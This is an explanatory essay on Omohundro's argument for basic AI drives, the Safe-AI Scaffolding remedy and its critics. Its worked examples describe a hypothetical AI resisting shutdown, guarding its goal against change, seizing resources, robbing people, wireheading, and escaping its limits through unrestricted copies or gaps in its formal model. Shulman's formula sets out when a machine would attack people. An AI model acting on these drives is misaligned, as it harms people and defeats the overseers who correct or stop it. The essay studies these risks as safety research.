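# Steve Omohundro's "Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence" and its argument for basic AI drives

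## What is the chapter, and what does it take from Omohundro's earlier papers?

"Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good" is a book chapter by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Springer published it in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays on whether machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and what would follow. Omohundro argues that a capable machine with almost any goal will come to protect itself, guard that goal against change and gather resources, unless its designers take steps to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called a version of the idea "instrumental convergence", and under that name it has become a common premise in arguments about the risks of AI.

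### The chess robot

Omohundro introduces the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win many games of chess against good opponents. The robot has no built-in self-protection, but it can't win games if it is unplugged. If it can foresee this, it will look for ways to keep its owner from unplugging it and, if the owner persists, for ways to stop the owner permanently. It would also resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess, its only goal. For the same reason, it will rarely change its goal on its own.

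The rest of the robot's bad behavior comes from trying to get better at chess. It studies computer science and rewrites its own code to make its algorithms faster, and it breaks into other people's machines to get extra computers. Money buys chess books, tutoring and computing time, and nothing in the robot's goal counts against robbery, so it may end up robbing people at cash machines. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath fixated on chess".

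He explains this using terms from economics. A rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs. Its utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it will win. It expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, and it believes there is a one in ten chance of being unplugged. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of 900. Guarding the plug takes time in which the robot could have won 20 games, but it cuts the risk to one in a hundred, so its expected utility is about 970. The robot therefore guards the plug, even though its utility function gives survival no value of its own.

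Guarding the plug is an instrumental goal, meaning that the robot pursues it only because it helps to reach another goal. Omohundro uses "drive" for an instrumental goal that many different goals lead to and that appears unless something counteracts it. He writes that a system can go against its drives but loses something by doing so, so the word suggests more compulsion than he means. He expects drives wherever a goal takes physical or computational resources to achieve, and he finds them in animals, corporations and political groups with simplistic goals.

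The sum above applies only if the robot's beliefs include the plug and its possible actions include doing something about it. A program that represents only the board and the legal moves can choose its moves perfectly rationally and still have no drive to stay switched on.

### Two titles and a line of papers

The chapter is the ninth in the book, on pages 161 to 176. It is in the part on concerns about artificial superintelligence, next to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on "friendly" AI. Short commentaries by other authors follow most chapters. The editors' online contents page, which uses the book's earlier title, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists commentaries on 17 of the 19 chapters after the introduction, including one on Omohundro's by Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach.

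That contents page lists the chapter under its working title, "Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence", which also appears in the heading of the commentary in the printed book. Omohundro had changed the title by 30 March 2012, when he posted the text on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. The working title came from a model in the chapter, in which a fully rational designer shapes machines with limited computing power to serve the designer's ends.

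Much of the content was about five years old by then. Omohundro presented an analysis of self-improving systems at the Singularity Summit in 2007. In the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he attributed four drives to these systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The chapter sorts its drives under nearly the same four headings. Some of its stranger details also date from 2007, including "energy encryption", a way of storing energy so that a thief cannot use it.

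The shorter and better-known paper is "The Basic AI Drives", which Omohundro presented in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. The AGI-08 contents page lists it among nine workshop papers, below the full-length ones. His ten-minute talk already included the chess robot. He used the example to reply to the roboticist Ron Arkin, who had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro told the audience that chess machines could be harmful too. CRC Press later reprinted the paper as the third chapter of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, directly after pieces by Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil.

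In 2011 Omohundro gave talks in Australia on what he called "rationally-shaped minds". The abstract of his Monash University talk already outlines the chapter's model of shaped machines, its progression from simple to self-improving systems, and its proposal to build safe, limited systems first. But he made a stronger claim in the abstract, where he described models in which "we can prove" that rational, self-modifying systems will avoid changing their utility functions. In the chapter he defines rational and shaped systems with formulas, but he argues for goal preservation in prose, without a theorem.

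The argument reached its widest audience two years after the chapter, through the journal article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), which grew out of a keynote in Oxford in December 2012. The article opens with the military and economic pressures behind autonomous systems, then makes much the same case as the chapter. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, announced it in a press release that was headlined *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* and included a comparison to *The Terminator*. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) told readers that a more logical robot was more likely to fight them to the death. Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Intelligent Technologies* reports 10,000 downloads in the first week and calls the article the most downloaded in the journal's history. Omohundro (2014) remarked in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* that most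 of the coverage focused on the dangers of uncontrolled AI. Far less of it concerned his proposals for addressing them, which take up a large part of the chapter.

### Why an irrational machine would lose out

All of this assumes that advanced machines will resemble the rational agent of economics. Omohundro argues that they will because other agents are exploitable, meaning that they can willingly accept each of a series of choices or bets that together lose resources for no gain. The chapter refers back to the 2007 paper for this argument.

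In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his Memphis presentation, Omohundro (2009) gives the simplest case, a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, the traveler drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, each time to reach a preferred city. The trip uses up time and fuel, and the traveler has the same reason as before to set off again. Someone selling the rides could keep collecting fares until the traveler ran out of money. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher one than Chicago, and Chicago a higher one than Memphis.

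When outcomes are uncertain, the equivalent is what Omohundro calls a "Dutch bet", a set of bets that the victim accepts willingly and is certain to lose money on. The expected utility theorem underlies both cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid out the theory in 1944 for situations with known probabilities, and later authors extended it to an agent's own subjective probabilities. In Omohundro's statement of the theorem, somebody or something can exploit an agent unless it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility for some utility function and some set of beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence).

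An exploitable agent can stay exploitable for a long time, though. Business rivals and competing species push an agent towards rationality only by exploiting faults they have already found. Omohundro uses this to explain why people are closer to rational in situations that were common in their evolutionary past than in others. He expects self-improving machines to be different because they can inspect their own designs for weaknesses that no rival has found yet. A machine might one day lose resources through any of these weaknesses, so it has a reason to repair them in advance. In the chapter he describes rational behavior as "a kind of attracting subspace" for minds that improve themselves, meaning a region they move towards wherever they start.

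In the talk he added the condition that the repair should not take too many resources. A driver who never gets the chance to make all three trips loses nothing through the circular preference, and a machine could sensibly leave a fault alone if fixing it would take more resources than the fault was ever likely to waste. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of the 2008 paper, notes that the theorem identifies which agents are exploitable but does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. The argument gives decent grounds for expecting machines to lose their wasteful inconsistencies, especially where rivals are looking for them, but weaker grounds for the claim near the start of the talk that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" will converge on the same architecture.

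### What changed between 2008 and 2012

The abstract of "The Basic AI Drives" (Omohundro, 2008) begins with a system's drives to model and improve itself, and the talk gives the reasons for them. Improvement is unusually valuable because a better algorithm benefits the system for its whole future. A botched change can do damage for just as long, so the system will want to understand itself before changing anything. It also has to keep its later versions working for its present goals, and for that it needs those goals written out clearly as a utility function. The argument then turns to protecting that function from change. Omohundro's example in the talk is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. Self-protection and acquiring resources come last.

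The chapter derives the same drives from the scarcity of physical resources. Almost every goal requires some space, time, matter and usable energy, and a system can generally do more for its goal with more of them. Omohundro therefore groups the drives by whether they lead a system to keep its resources, get more of them, use them efficiently or find new ways to turn them into something it values. Self-improvement, the starting point in 2008, now follows from the drive for efficiency.

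The new order widens the argument. The case for self-protection and resource-gathering no longer depends on a machine redesigning itself, because a system that cannot rewrite its own code still needs energy and can still lose it. Omohundro now applies the drives even to insects that act on fixed responses. He still relies on self-improvement for the claim that machines will become more rational than people. He kept to this order afterwards, and *Rational agents have universal drives*, which he posted in February 2013 as an excerpt from the 2014 article, also starts from resources.

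Goal preservation survives the change of order, with slightly different exceptions. In the Memphis talk Omohundro listed three cases in which an agent might want to alter its own utility function:

- The function refers to itself. An agent might, for instance, value the time during which its stored utility function reads zero, and the best way to serve that goal is to overwrite the function.
- Storing the function takes up so much space that the agent gains by deleting parts it does not expect to use.
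- The agent gains by adding a taste for costly revenge and letting others see it, because the threat then deters them. Omohundro credited this case to the researcher Carl Shulman.

The chapter keeps the cases of storage and revenge. The self-referring function no longer appears as an exception, though Omohundro's list of "perverse" systems, which he sets aside as irrelevant to practical technology, includes agents whose goal is to change their goal. As a limit on self-preservation, he says an agent would willingly sacrifice itself if it became convinced that another system was just as committed to the agent's goal and could use the agent's resources better. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes a similar case, of two AIs that share goals, among its rare exceptions.

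The chapter spends only a couple of sentences on "wireheading", which the 2008 paper treated as a separate danger. A system wireheads when it tampers with its own measure of success and stops doing the work, as laboratory rats did when they could press a lever to stimulate the reward areas of their brains. The 2008 paper gives a real example from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. One of Eurisko's rules only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers, which earned it a very high rating. In the talk, Omohundro said that a chess robot will wirehead if its goal is to raise the number in an internal win counter, but not if its goal concerns actual games. The chapter says only that systems will have drives to protect themselves against wireheading. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014)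 surveyed the proposed solutions and was less confident, concluding that the problem remained unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving systems.

Omohundro makes two main additions in the chapter. He uses a model of shaped machines, the source of the old title, to extend the argument to systems too limited to be fully rational. He also proposes a remedy, the "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy of building provably constrained systems first and using them to help design more powerful ones. His 2008 talk ended with little more than a call to combine artificial intelligence with human values. He also said in that talk that trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was "a hopeless task", because an intelligent machine would treat any barrier as another problem to solve. By 2011, the safety properties he hoped to guarantee by mathematical proof included precise limits on self-improvement.

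## How does the chapter derive drives from rational choice, and what remedy does it offer?

Omohundro begins with an agent that has unlimited computing power, because he can write down exactly what such an agent would do. He then asks how much of its behavior carries over to machines with limited computing power.

### The formula for rational action

The agent acts over N steps. At each step it receives a sensation, meaning whatever its sensors register, and then chooses an action. In a shortened notation, Omohundro's formula for the rational action at step t is:

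$$a_t = \operatorname{argmax}_{a} \sum_{s} U(s)\, P(s \mid a_{\text{past}},\, a,\, a_{\text{later}})$$

- $s$ is a complete sequence of N sensations. By step t the agent knows the first t of them and has to consider every possibility for the rest.
- $a_{\text{past}}$ stands for the actions it has already taken, $a$ for the action it is considering now, and $a_{\text{later}}$ for the rational actions it will choose afterwards.
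- $U$ is the utility function, which gives a number to each complete sequence of sensations.
- $P$ is the "prior", the agent's initial beliefs about how likely each sequence of sensations is, given a sequence of actions.
- $\sum$ adds up the results over all possible futures, and argmax picks the action that makes the total largest.

The total for each action is its expected utility. Sequences that conflict with what the agent has already sensed drop out of the sum. This has the same effect as updating by Bayes' rule, so the agent needs no separate rule for learning.

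The number of possible sequences quickly makes the calculation impractical. With S possible sensations and A possible actions at each of N steps, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations. Ten sensations, ten actions and ten steps require about 10^21 operations, which would take a computer performing 10^18 operations a second about 17 minutes. Twenty steps require about 2 × 10^41 operations, which would take the same computer several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

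### Machines that can't afford the formula

Real agents therefore fall short of full rationality, and could do so in endless ways. Omohundro limits the possibilities by considering only systems shaped for a purpose. Evolution shapes animals to survive and replicate, markets shape corporations to make profits, and researchers shape AI systems to behave as intended.

In his model, a fully rational shaper chooses a machine from a class C of systems with limited computing power. The machine is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed set of internal states. Its transition function T determines the next state from the current state and the latest sensation, and its action function A assigns an action to each state. Writing $x_t$ for the state at time t, the shaper picks the pair of functions that solves:

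$$\operatorname{argmax}_{(A,T)\in C} \sum_{s} U(s)\, P(s \mid A(x_1),\ldots,A(x_N))$$

Here $s$ is still a complete sequence of sensations, but U and P now belong to the shaper. The machine may contain no utility function, since the shaper has done the computationally demanding reasoning in advance.

The shaper's choice depends on how much computing the machine can have. With almost none, the best machine repeats a single action forever. Omohundro's example is a short line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right, where always moving left is perfectly rational. A little more computing lets the machine respond directly to what it senses. On a grid with a reward in the middle and punishments around the outside, the machine only has to sense whether each of its two coordinates is negative, zero or positive, and step towards zero.

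Memory becomes useful when the shaper doesn't know everything about the machine's surroundings. In the "two-armed bandit" problem, two levers pay out at unknown rates. The best machine tries both until it is confident enough about which is better, then keeps pulling that one. Deliberation becomes useful when the machine could be in any of several complicated environments and lacks the memory to store a full set of responses for each. Instead, it stores a compressed model of each environment, works out which one applies, deletes the others and reasons from the one it keeps.

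Further up the ladder, meta-reasoning systems model parts of their own thinking, for example to decide how long to spend on a problem. Self-improving systems can model and redesign every part of themselves, and machines that carry out the full formula are at the top. In slides for his 2011 talks in Australia, Omohundro calls it a "conjecture" that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind their computing power allows. This is more cautious than his claim about convergence in Memphis.

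As computing power grows, the expected utility of the best available machine never falls, because the shaper can always leave the extra power unused. It usually rises quickly at first, while the machine captures the broad structure of its environment, and then levels off. If computing uses resources, the shaper should stop adding power when another unit would take away as much utility as it adds. Omohundro uses this to explain why insects persist alongside mammals. In a simple enough niche, the benefits of a larger brain don't justify the resources it needs.

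### From scarce resources to drives

Omohundro applies the same reasoning to four physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. An agent can't use the same resource for two jobs at once, and it can never recover time or free energy once it has used them. Agents with very different goals end up with the same drives because they all need these resources.

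Extra resources can't reduce an agent's utility if the agent can leave them unused without losing utility. But it will have a drive to acquire them only if they add more utility than the effort of getting them uses up. This is plausible for a robot that wants to win as many games as possible, but much less so for one that wants to win a single game.

The self-protective drives form the largest group. Besides resisting shutdown, a system has reason to strengthen its structure, keep spare copies of important information and, because accidents tend to be local, spread itself out. Other agents may want its resources, so it also has reason to detect lies, reject manipulation and defend its body and computers.

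Replication is also one of these drives, though it depends on exactly what the utility function counts. A chess robot might value only games that the original program plays on the original hardware, or it might also value games played by its copies. If it values the copies' games, it will make as many copies as it can, and losing a few will matter less. Its drive to preserve itself is strongest when only the original's games count.

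The utility function itself is the component that Omohundro calls the most precious, because an agent that lost it could end up working against its present goals. The agent judges any proposed change by the function it has now, and by that standard a new goal will usually look worse. The 2011 slides present this as one of four "theorems", according to which rational systems:

- won't change their utility functions,
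- will resist attempts by others to change them,
- will resist shutdown, and
- will seek more resources.

The slides also list the assumptions that the mind is external to its environment, that utility depends on the environment, that self-modification uses up utility, and that actions are effective but also use up utility. The chapter includes no proofs of these theorems, but the reasoning behind the first is easy to reconstruct. An agent already chooses the best actions according to its present utility function, so a new function could at best lead it to the same choices, and making the change would use up utility.

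The assumptions also explain the exceptions for storage and revenge. An agent so short of resources that it deletes part of its utility function to save space gains from self-modification instead of losing by it. A taste for revenge deters attacks only because others can react to what is in the agent's mind, which breaks the assumption that the mind is outside its environment. Shutdown also fits that assumption poorly, because no one could switch off a mind that really was outside its environment.

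Some of the self-protective drives are peaceful. When two agents are well matched, neither can win outright and a fight wastes resources on both sides, so each has a drive to seek peace. Omohundro suggests ways to strengthen this incentive. With energy encryption, for example, an agent would delete the key to its stored energy if attacked, so others would do better to trade. He also cites the game theorist Abraham Neyman, who showed that automata of limited size can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any single round by betraying the other. None of this protects people from a much stronger machine, because an agent with far more resources than another can simply take what the other has.

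The acquisition drives lead agents to explore, to find new sources of energy and to gather information, including by spying. They also give agents a reason to hurry, because an agent that gets a resource sooner can use it for longer. When someone else owns the resource, the agent may trade, manipulate, steal or dominate, depending on how strong the owner is.

The efficiency drives include self-improvement, which uses resources once and benefits the agent afterwards, and balancing resources between the agent's parts. If another unit of memory would add more utility in one part than in another, the agent should move memory there until the gains are equal. A rarely needed memory can still be worth keeping if a great deal depends on it.

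The chapter names the creativity drives but sets them aside because the other groups cause bigger problems. The abstract, which is on Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), doesn't include the creativity drives in its list.

### An illustration with numbers

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a chess robot has a 50% chance of being unplugged if it does nothing, and will win 60 games if it stays on. The expected utility of doing nothing is 30. Resisting lowers its utility by the equivalent of 5 games but cuts the risk to 10%, which gives 0.9 × 60 − 5 = 49, so the robot resists.

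The robot's designer could subtract a penalty from its utility whenever it resists. Any penalty above 19 would make doing nothing the better choice. But the penalty needed depends on how many games the robot could win. If it could win 600, doing nothing would be worth 300 and resisting 535, so the penalty would have to exceed 235.

Changing whose wins count can remove the problem without a penalty. Suppose the robot values wins by any machine, and an equally good one would replace it. Doing nothing now gives 60 wins, because a machine wins the games whether or not the robot is replaced, while resisting gives 55. Omohundro expects even such a robot to lean towards self-preservation, since it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of another machine's. In this example, it lets itself be replaced only if it expects its replacement to win more than 47.5 games.

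### Safe-AI Scaffolding

The penalty is an example of the obvious remedy, adding a term to the utility function for each unwanted behavior. Omohundro uses the robot that robs people at cash machines to show how this fails. Its designer makes it feel "revulsion" within 10 feet of a machine, so it robs people from 10 feet away. If the designer penalizes stealing money, the robot steals something else or gets money in a way that doesn't count as stealing. If the designer penalizes using force, the robot hires people to do the job. Money is still useful for chess, so the robot keeps looking for gaps in the penalties, and the designer has to anticipate all of them.

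In an article that Self-Aware Systems posted in January 2012, Omohundro had suggested giving systems values that counter the drives. A system could place little value on resources outside a fixed pool and a high value on shutting down gracefully in specified circumstances. Another value could require it to get human approval before modifying itself. The chapter likewise proposes tightly limited systems, such as ones that run only on a particular machine, for a fixed time and on a fixed energy budget. Omohundro accepts that they will be less powerful and less able to deal creatively with surprises.

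Omohundro wants to enforce such limits with mathematical proof. Engineers would write a formal model of the hardware and software, then prove that a program running on it will not violate a stated constraint. In 2011 he hoped to prove, among other properties, that any computation the program starts will obey the same limits. Otherwise, a program could escape its limits by launching an unrestricted copy of itself.

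The guarantees have to be probabilistic, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the computer's memory. They also apply only to the model of the machine. According to the slides, "Proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model," and today's hardware isn't designed for accurate modeling. If the constraints conflict with a system's goals, it has a reason to look for differences between the model and the real machine and exploit them.

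Omohundro therefore prefers systems that want to obey their constraints. This is harder to guarantee, because a system might want to obey but not be smart enough to find an action that satisfies the constraints. His compromise is a hybrid that searches for good actions but also has built-in ones that provably satisfy the constraints. For example, it might switch itself off whenever anything is not as expected.

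These limited systems are the scaffolding. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares them to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until it is complete and can support itself. The roadmap in a second set of Omohundro's 2011 slides has these stages:

1. Build limited systems with provable safety properties on existing hardware.
2. Use them to design a "global immune system" against dangerous machines, a social contract for AI systems, and utility functions that serve people.
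3. Use them also to design hardware that is easier to model, and a second generation of systems with fewer constraints but stronger formal guarantees.
4. Use the second generation to improve on these designs and to build the third, and so on.

Working in stages lets people build the first systems before settling what human values are. To show how hard that question is, Omohundro gives the example of a machine that maximizes the sum of everyone's utility. It might prefer a vast population of people who barely survive to a smaller one whose members are all very happy, a result the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "Repugnant Conclusion". Omohundro hopes that the early systems will help people think through such questions and design laws that other machines can enforce once people can no longer directly control the most powerful ones.

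In the 2013 post, Omohundro acknowledges that catching harmful systems early seems to require pervasive surveillance. He hopes that intelligent systems could watch only for precisely specified dangerous behavior and provably keep everything else private.

The plan depends on a first generation of systems that is limited enough for people to prove it safe, yet capable enough to help with problems they haven't solved. Omohundro gives general reasons to expect this but doesn't describe a system that would meet both conditions.

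### Provable safety since 2023

Omohundro later developed the idea with the physicist Max Tegmark. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should consist of "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run only this code, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesizers would check for compliance before acting. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be small, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is also valid whatever the goals of the AI that produced it, so this plan relies less than the chapter does on machines having obedience as a goal.

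Finding the proofs has become easier. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports tests in which people supplied only the specification and AI wrote the code and the proof. The AI succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. ARIA, a British government research agency, had planned to fund specialized AI for a related programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this part of the programme because it expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities.

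Critics say the main difficulty is modeling the world. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers formally verified its landing software. This gave them assurance about bugs in the code but did not guarantee a safe landing. The problem is worse in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to require proof that a design is safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

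Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems specifically to be provably safe. He said his focus was on securing infrastructure against attacks by AI. A defense of the wider approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. These answers are good for a firewall or a computer chip, where the designers control most of what matters, but much weaker for a new virus, because nobody knows how to put a reliable upper limit on the harm it could do.

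Designing for proof also makes some recent impossibility results less damaging, because engineers need to certify only the programs they intend to use, not every safe program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) identifies a limit that more computing power can't remove from any sound formal verification system, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its conclusion in its title.

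The practical ambitions have narrowed. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely (*Safeguarded AI*), and the programme had moved £18 million to verification tools and chosen cybersecurity as its initial focus. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area, but notes that formal models of how AI affects its environment remain hard to build. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the work of finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will still have to check.

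## What have critics objected, and how far do the objections hold?

The first criticism of Omohundro (2012) comes directly after the chapter, in a three-page commentary called "Natural Born Cooperators" by Colin Allen, a philosopher of cognitive science, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist. Allen and Wallach, who had already written a book together on how to build moral machines, mostly attack Omohundro's picture of intelligence. Later critics concentrated on the drives, asking how likely they are, which machines could have them, and whether an agent would really keep its goal.

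### Computing power and the ladder of minds

Omohundro opens by predicting that computers will soon match the power of the human brain. Allen and Wallach reply that nobody knows what that power is. Even the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has genes for at least 220 known kinds of channel and receptor, and perhaps 1,000 more receptors whose role is unclear. They add that intelligence depends on how the parts are arranged. They point out that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, like a tractor, could do many things that no squirrel can, but it lacked a squirrel's adaptive intelligence.

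This counts against forecasts of when capable machines will arrive, but it does little to weaken the argument for the drives, which Omohundro expects in any machine that is capable enough. He also doesn't assume that computing power is sufficient in his ranking of minds, which runs from fixed responses to full rationality. But he has a fully rational shaper find the best arrangement at each level, which leaves out how hard that is for real engineers.

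Allen and Wallach also call the ladder untestable. They ask how anyone could tell whether a squirrel is a learner, a reasoner or a self-improver, and Omohundro gives no criteria. Squirrels still misjudge roads, which doesn't suggest steady progress towards rationality. Omohundro can answer that cars are recent and that evolution hasn't had time to correct the fault. But if the theory fits squirrels whether or not they cross roads well, their road-crossing can't be used to test it.

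The same problem affects the phrase "as rational as possible". Allen and Wallach suspect that it covers any simple rule of thumb that happens to work, in which case the thesis predicts nothing. The chapter does define the phrase through its model of shaped machines. The definition gives firm predictions in Omohundro's toy worlds, where the class of machines, the shaper's goal and the shaper's beliefs are all known. But nobody knows all three for a squirrel, so a biologist could choose them after observing squirrels, to fit whatever they do.

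Allen and Wallach don't mention a related weakness. Omohundro says the drives apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to rational ones, and his example is insects that dodge predators by fixed responses. But evolution shaped insects to survive and replicate, so self-protection was part of what they were shaped for. The example doesn't show that a machine shaped to play chess would protect itself. In Omohundro's model, a shaper who wanted a working off switch would choose a machine that lets people use it, if one were available. The model assumes a perfect shaper, so it leaves out the danger that real designers will build something other than what they would have chosen.

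### Natural born cooperators?

Allen and Wallach's main complaint, which the title of their commentary refers to, is that Omohundro revives *Homo economicus*, the selfish maximizer of twentieth-century economics. They note that the economics textbook he cites dates from 1995. Even bacteria cooperate, through "quorum sensing", releasing chemical signals and changing their behavior when enough neighbors are present. Biologists also have models of how cooperation evolves among relatives and within groups.

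However, an agent can maximize expected utility without being selfish, because its utility function can give weight to others' welfare. Omohundro says most people's goals are compassionate in a way the chess robot's are not. The robot would also cooperate whenever that won it more games. The biology is more of a problem for his supporting claim that natural selection makes organisms increasingly rational, and for his use of animals as examples of the drives.

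Omohundro had also addressed cooperation. The abstract of a January 2009 talk, Omohundro (2009), *Co-opetition in Economics, Biology, and AI*, begins with the growing emphasis on cooperation in biology and economics. In August 2011, according to Self-Aware Systems, he told an audience in Melbourne that the human yearning for cooperation has "deep universal sources". In the printed chapter, he recommends a book by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis on the origins of human cooperation, and proposes a society of machines that would penalize those that don't cooperate.

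Allen and Wallach may not have seen all of this, because they seem to have been answering an earlier draft. They attribute to Omohundro the view that only agents at a competitive disadvantage will feel a "cooperative drive". The printed chapter instead gives a "peace-seeking drive" to any agent that believes it could not take over the other. That includes the slightly stronger of two well-matched rivals. Allen and Wallach also quote "a simple utility function" where the book has "a simply stated goal", and "biological system" where it has "biological organism". Their heading uses the old title.

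Their complaint still applies when one side is far stronger, because the chapter then gives the stronger agent no drive towards peace. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes one alternative, mutualism, in which each group provides something the other values. This could protect people from a stronger machine, but only while trading with them serves its goals better than taking what they have or doing without them.

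### The giant cheesecake

The most pointed charge in Allen and Wallach's commentary is that Omohundro commits the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" with his chess robot. The term is Yudkowsky's, from the next chapter of the book, and it means inferring what a machine will do from what it can do. For example, someone might reason that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out whether the machine would want to bake them.

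Omohundro doesn't commit the fallacy Allen and Wallach attribute to him, which is assuming that an AI will do something because it can. He gives the robot a motive for each step, which is to win more games. Yudkowsky's discussion of the fallacy even supports one of the drives. Some people assume that an AI able to rewrite its own goals will do so, and he replies that it also needs a motive, just as he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. This is essentially Omohundro's argument for goal preservation. Allen and Wallach could have found better support in the same essay, where Yudkowsky warns against generalizing about all possible minds, because Omohundro generalizes about almost all goals.

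Their next objection is stronger. They doubt that the behavior Omohundro describes would maximize the robot's expected utility. Wanting money does not by itself give the robot a reason to rob people, since it might earn money by giving chess lessons. Robbery would also attract the police, who could confiscate the robot and stop it from playing chess. Omohundro himself observes that monitoring and punishment keep even most human sociopaths within social norms.

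Carl Shulman had already examined this question. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of aggression depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of attacking, given that an attack might fail. Let C be the machine's utility if it cooperates, S its utility if an attack succeeds and F its utility if an attack fails, where S is greater than F. If p is the probability of success, attacking is better when:

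$$pS + (1-p)F > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

Suppose a chess robot would win 900 games by cooperating, 1,000 after a successful attack and none after a failed one. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. If a successful attack would give the robot enough computers to win 10,000 games, a chance above 9% is enough.

A machine that is unsure of winning therefore has a weaker motive to fight. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what they get by cooperating and what they could seize. In the formula, both measures bring C closer to S and raise the chance of success needed to justify an attack. The protection weakens as machines become more powerful, because a machine almost certain to win will attack for a small gain. Allen and Wallach's doubt is therefore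 reasonable for one robot at a cash machine, but it offers much less reassurance about a machine that nobody could stop.

Allen and Wallach accept that machines people can live with will require careful design. But they want designers to learn from how evolution actually works and from the forms of moral agency it has produced, whereas Omohundro starts from an ideal of rationality. They also say that arguments for the singularity fall far short of scientific rigor. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who were more sympathetic, partly agreed about the argument for the drives. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they found it intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to give it a formal model.

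### Could, or very likely would?

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a different approach in *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines the 2008 paper. They split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an ordinary AI design could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain. Omohundro describes a route by which a machine with an innocent goal could acquire the drives, and every step along it serves the goal. The strong claim needs further assumptions:

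- Superintelligent machines would have different motivations from many people, or else people would develop the drives too if they became superintelligent.
- For a machine that isn't yet fully rational, the advantages of being harder to exploit outweigh the dangers of becoming an expected utility maximizer.
- The utility functions of realistic machines are similar enough to allow general claims about nearly all of them.
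- The drives are so strong that a machine would sacrifice anything else to its goal.

One objection is that people may be counterexamples to the drive toward rationality. Many people turn down high-powered careers or sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. One reader replied in the comments that giving up some rationality for pleasure is no counterexample, because rationality is a means and pleasure is an end, just as people who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti may still have wanted the money. Another reader pointed out that learning takes people a lot of time and effort, while their lives are short and they care much less about the distant future than about the present.

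These replies explain why people don't pursue intelligence and wealth without limit, but they also weaken the claim that the drives are universal. For someone with modest goals, gaining more resources soon stops being worth the effort. The same could be true of a machine with modest goals, even if it never aged.

The second assumption is that an exploitable machine will make itself rational. Armstrong and his co-authors call expected utility maximizers "totalitarian", because they will sacrifice anything missing from their utility function for the smallest gain in what it includes. A machine with a looser set of values might therefore hesitate to write them down as one function, since it could permanently lose any value it left out. The less it understood itself, the greater this danger would be. Staying slightly exploitable could be reasonable. People buy overpriced extended warranties without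 going bankrupt, and members of a group might even agree to give up some individual rationality to stay together.

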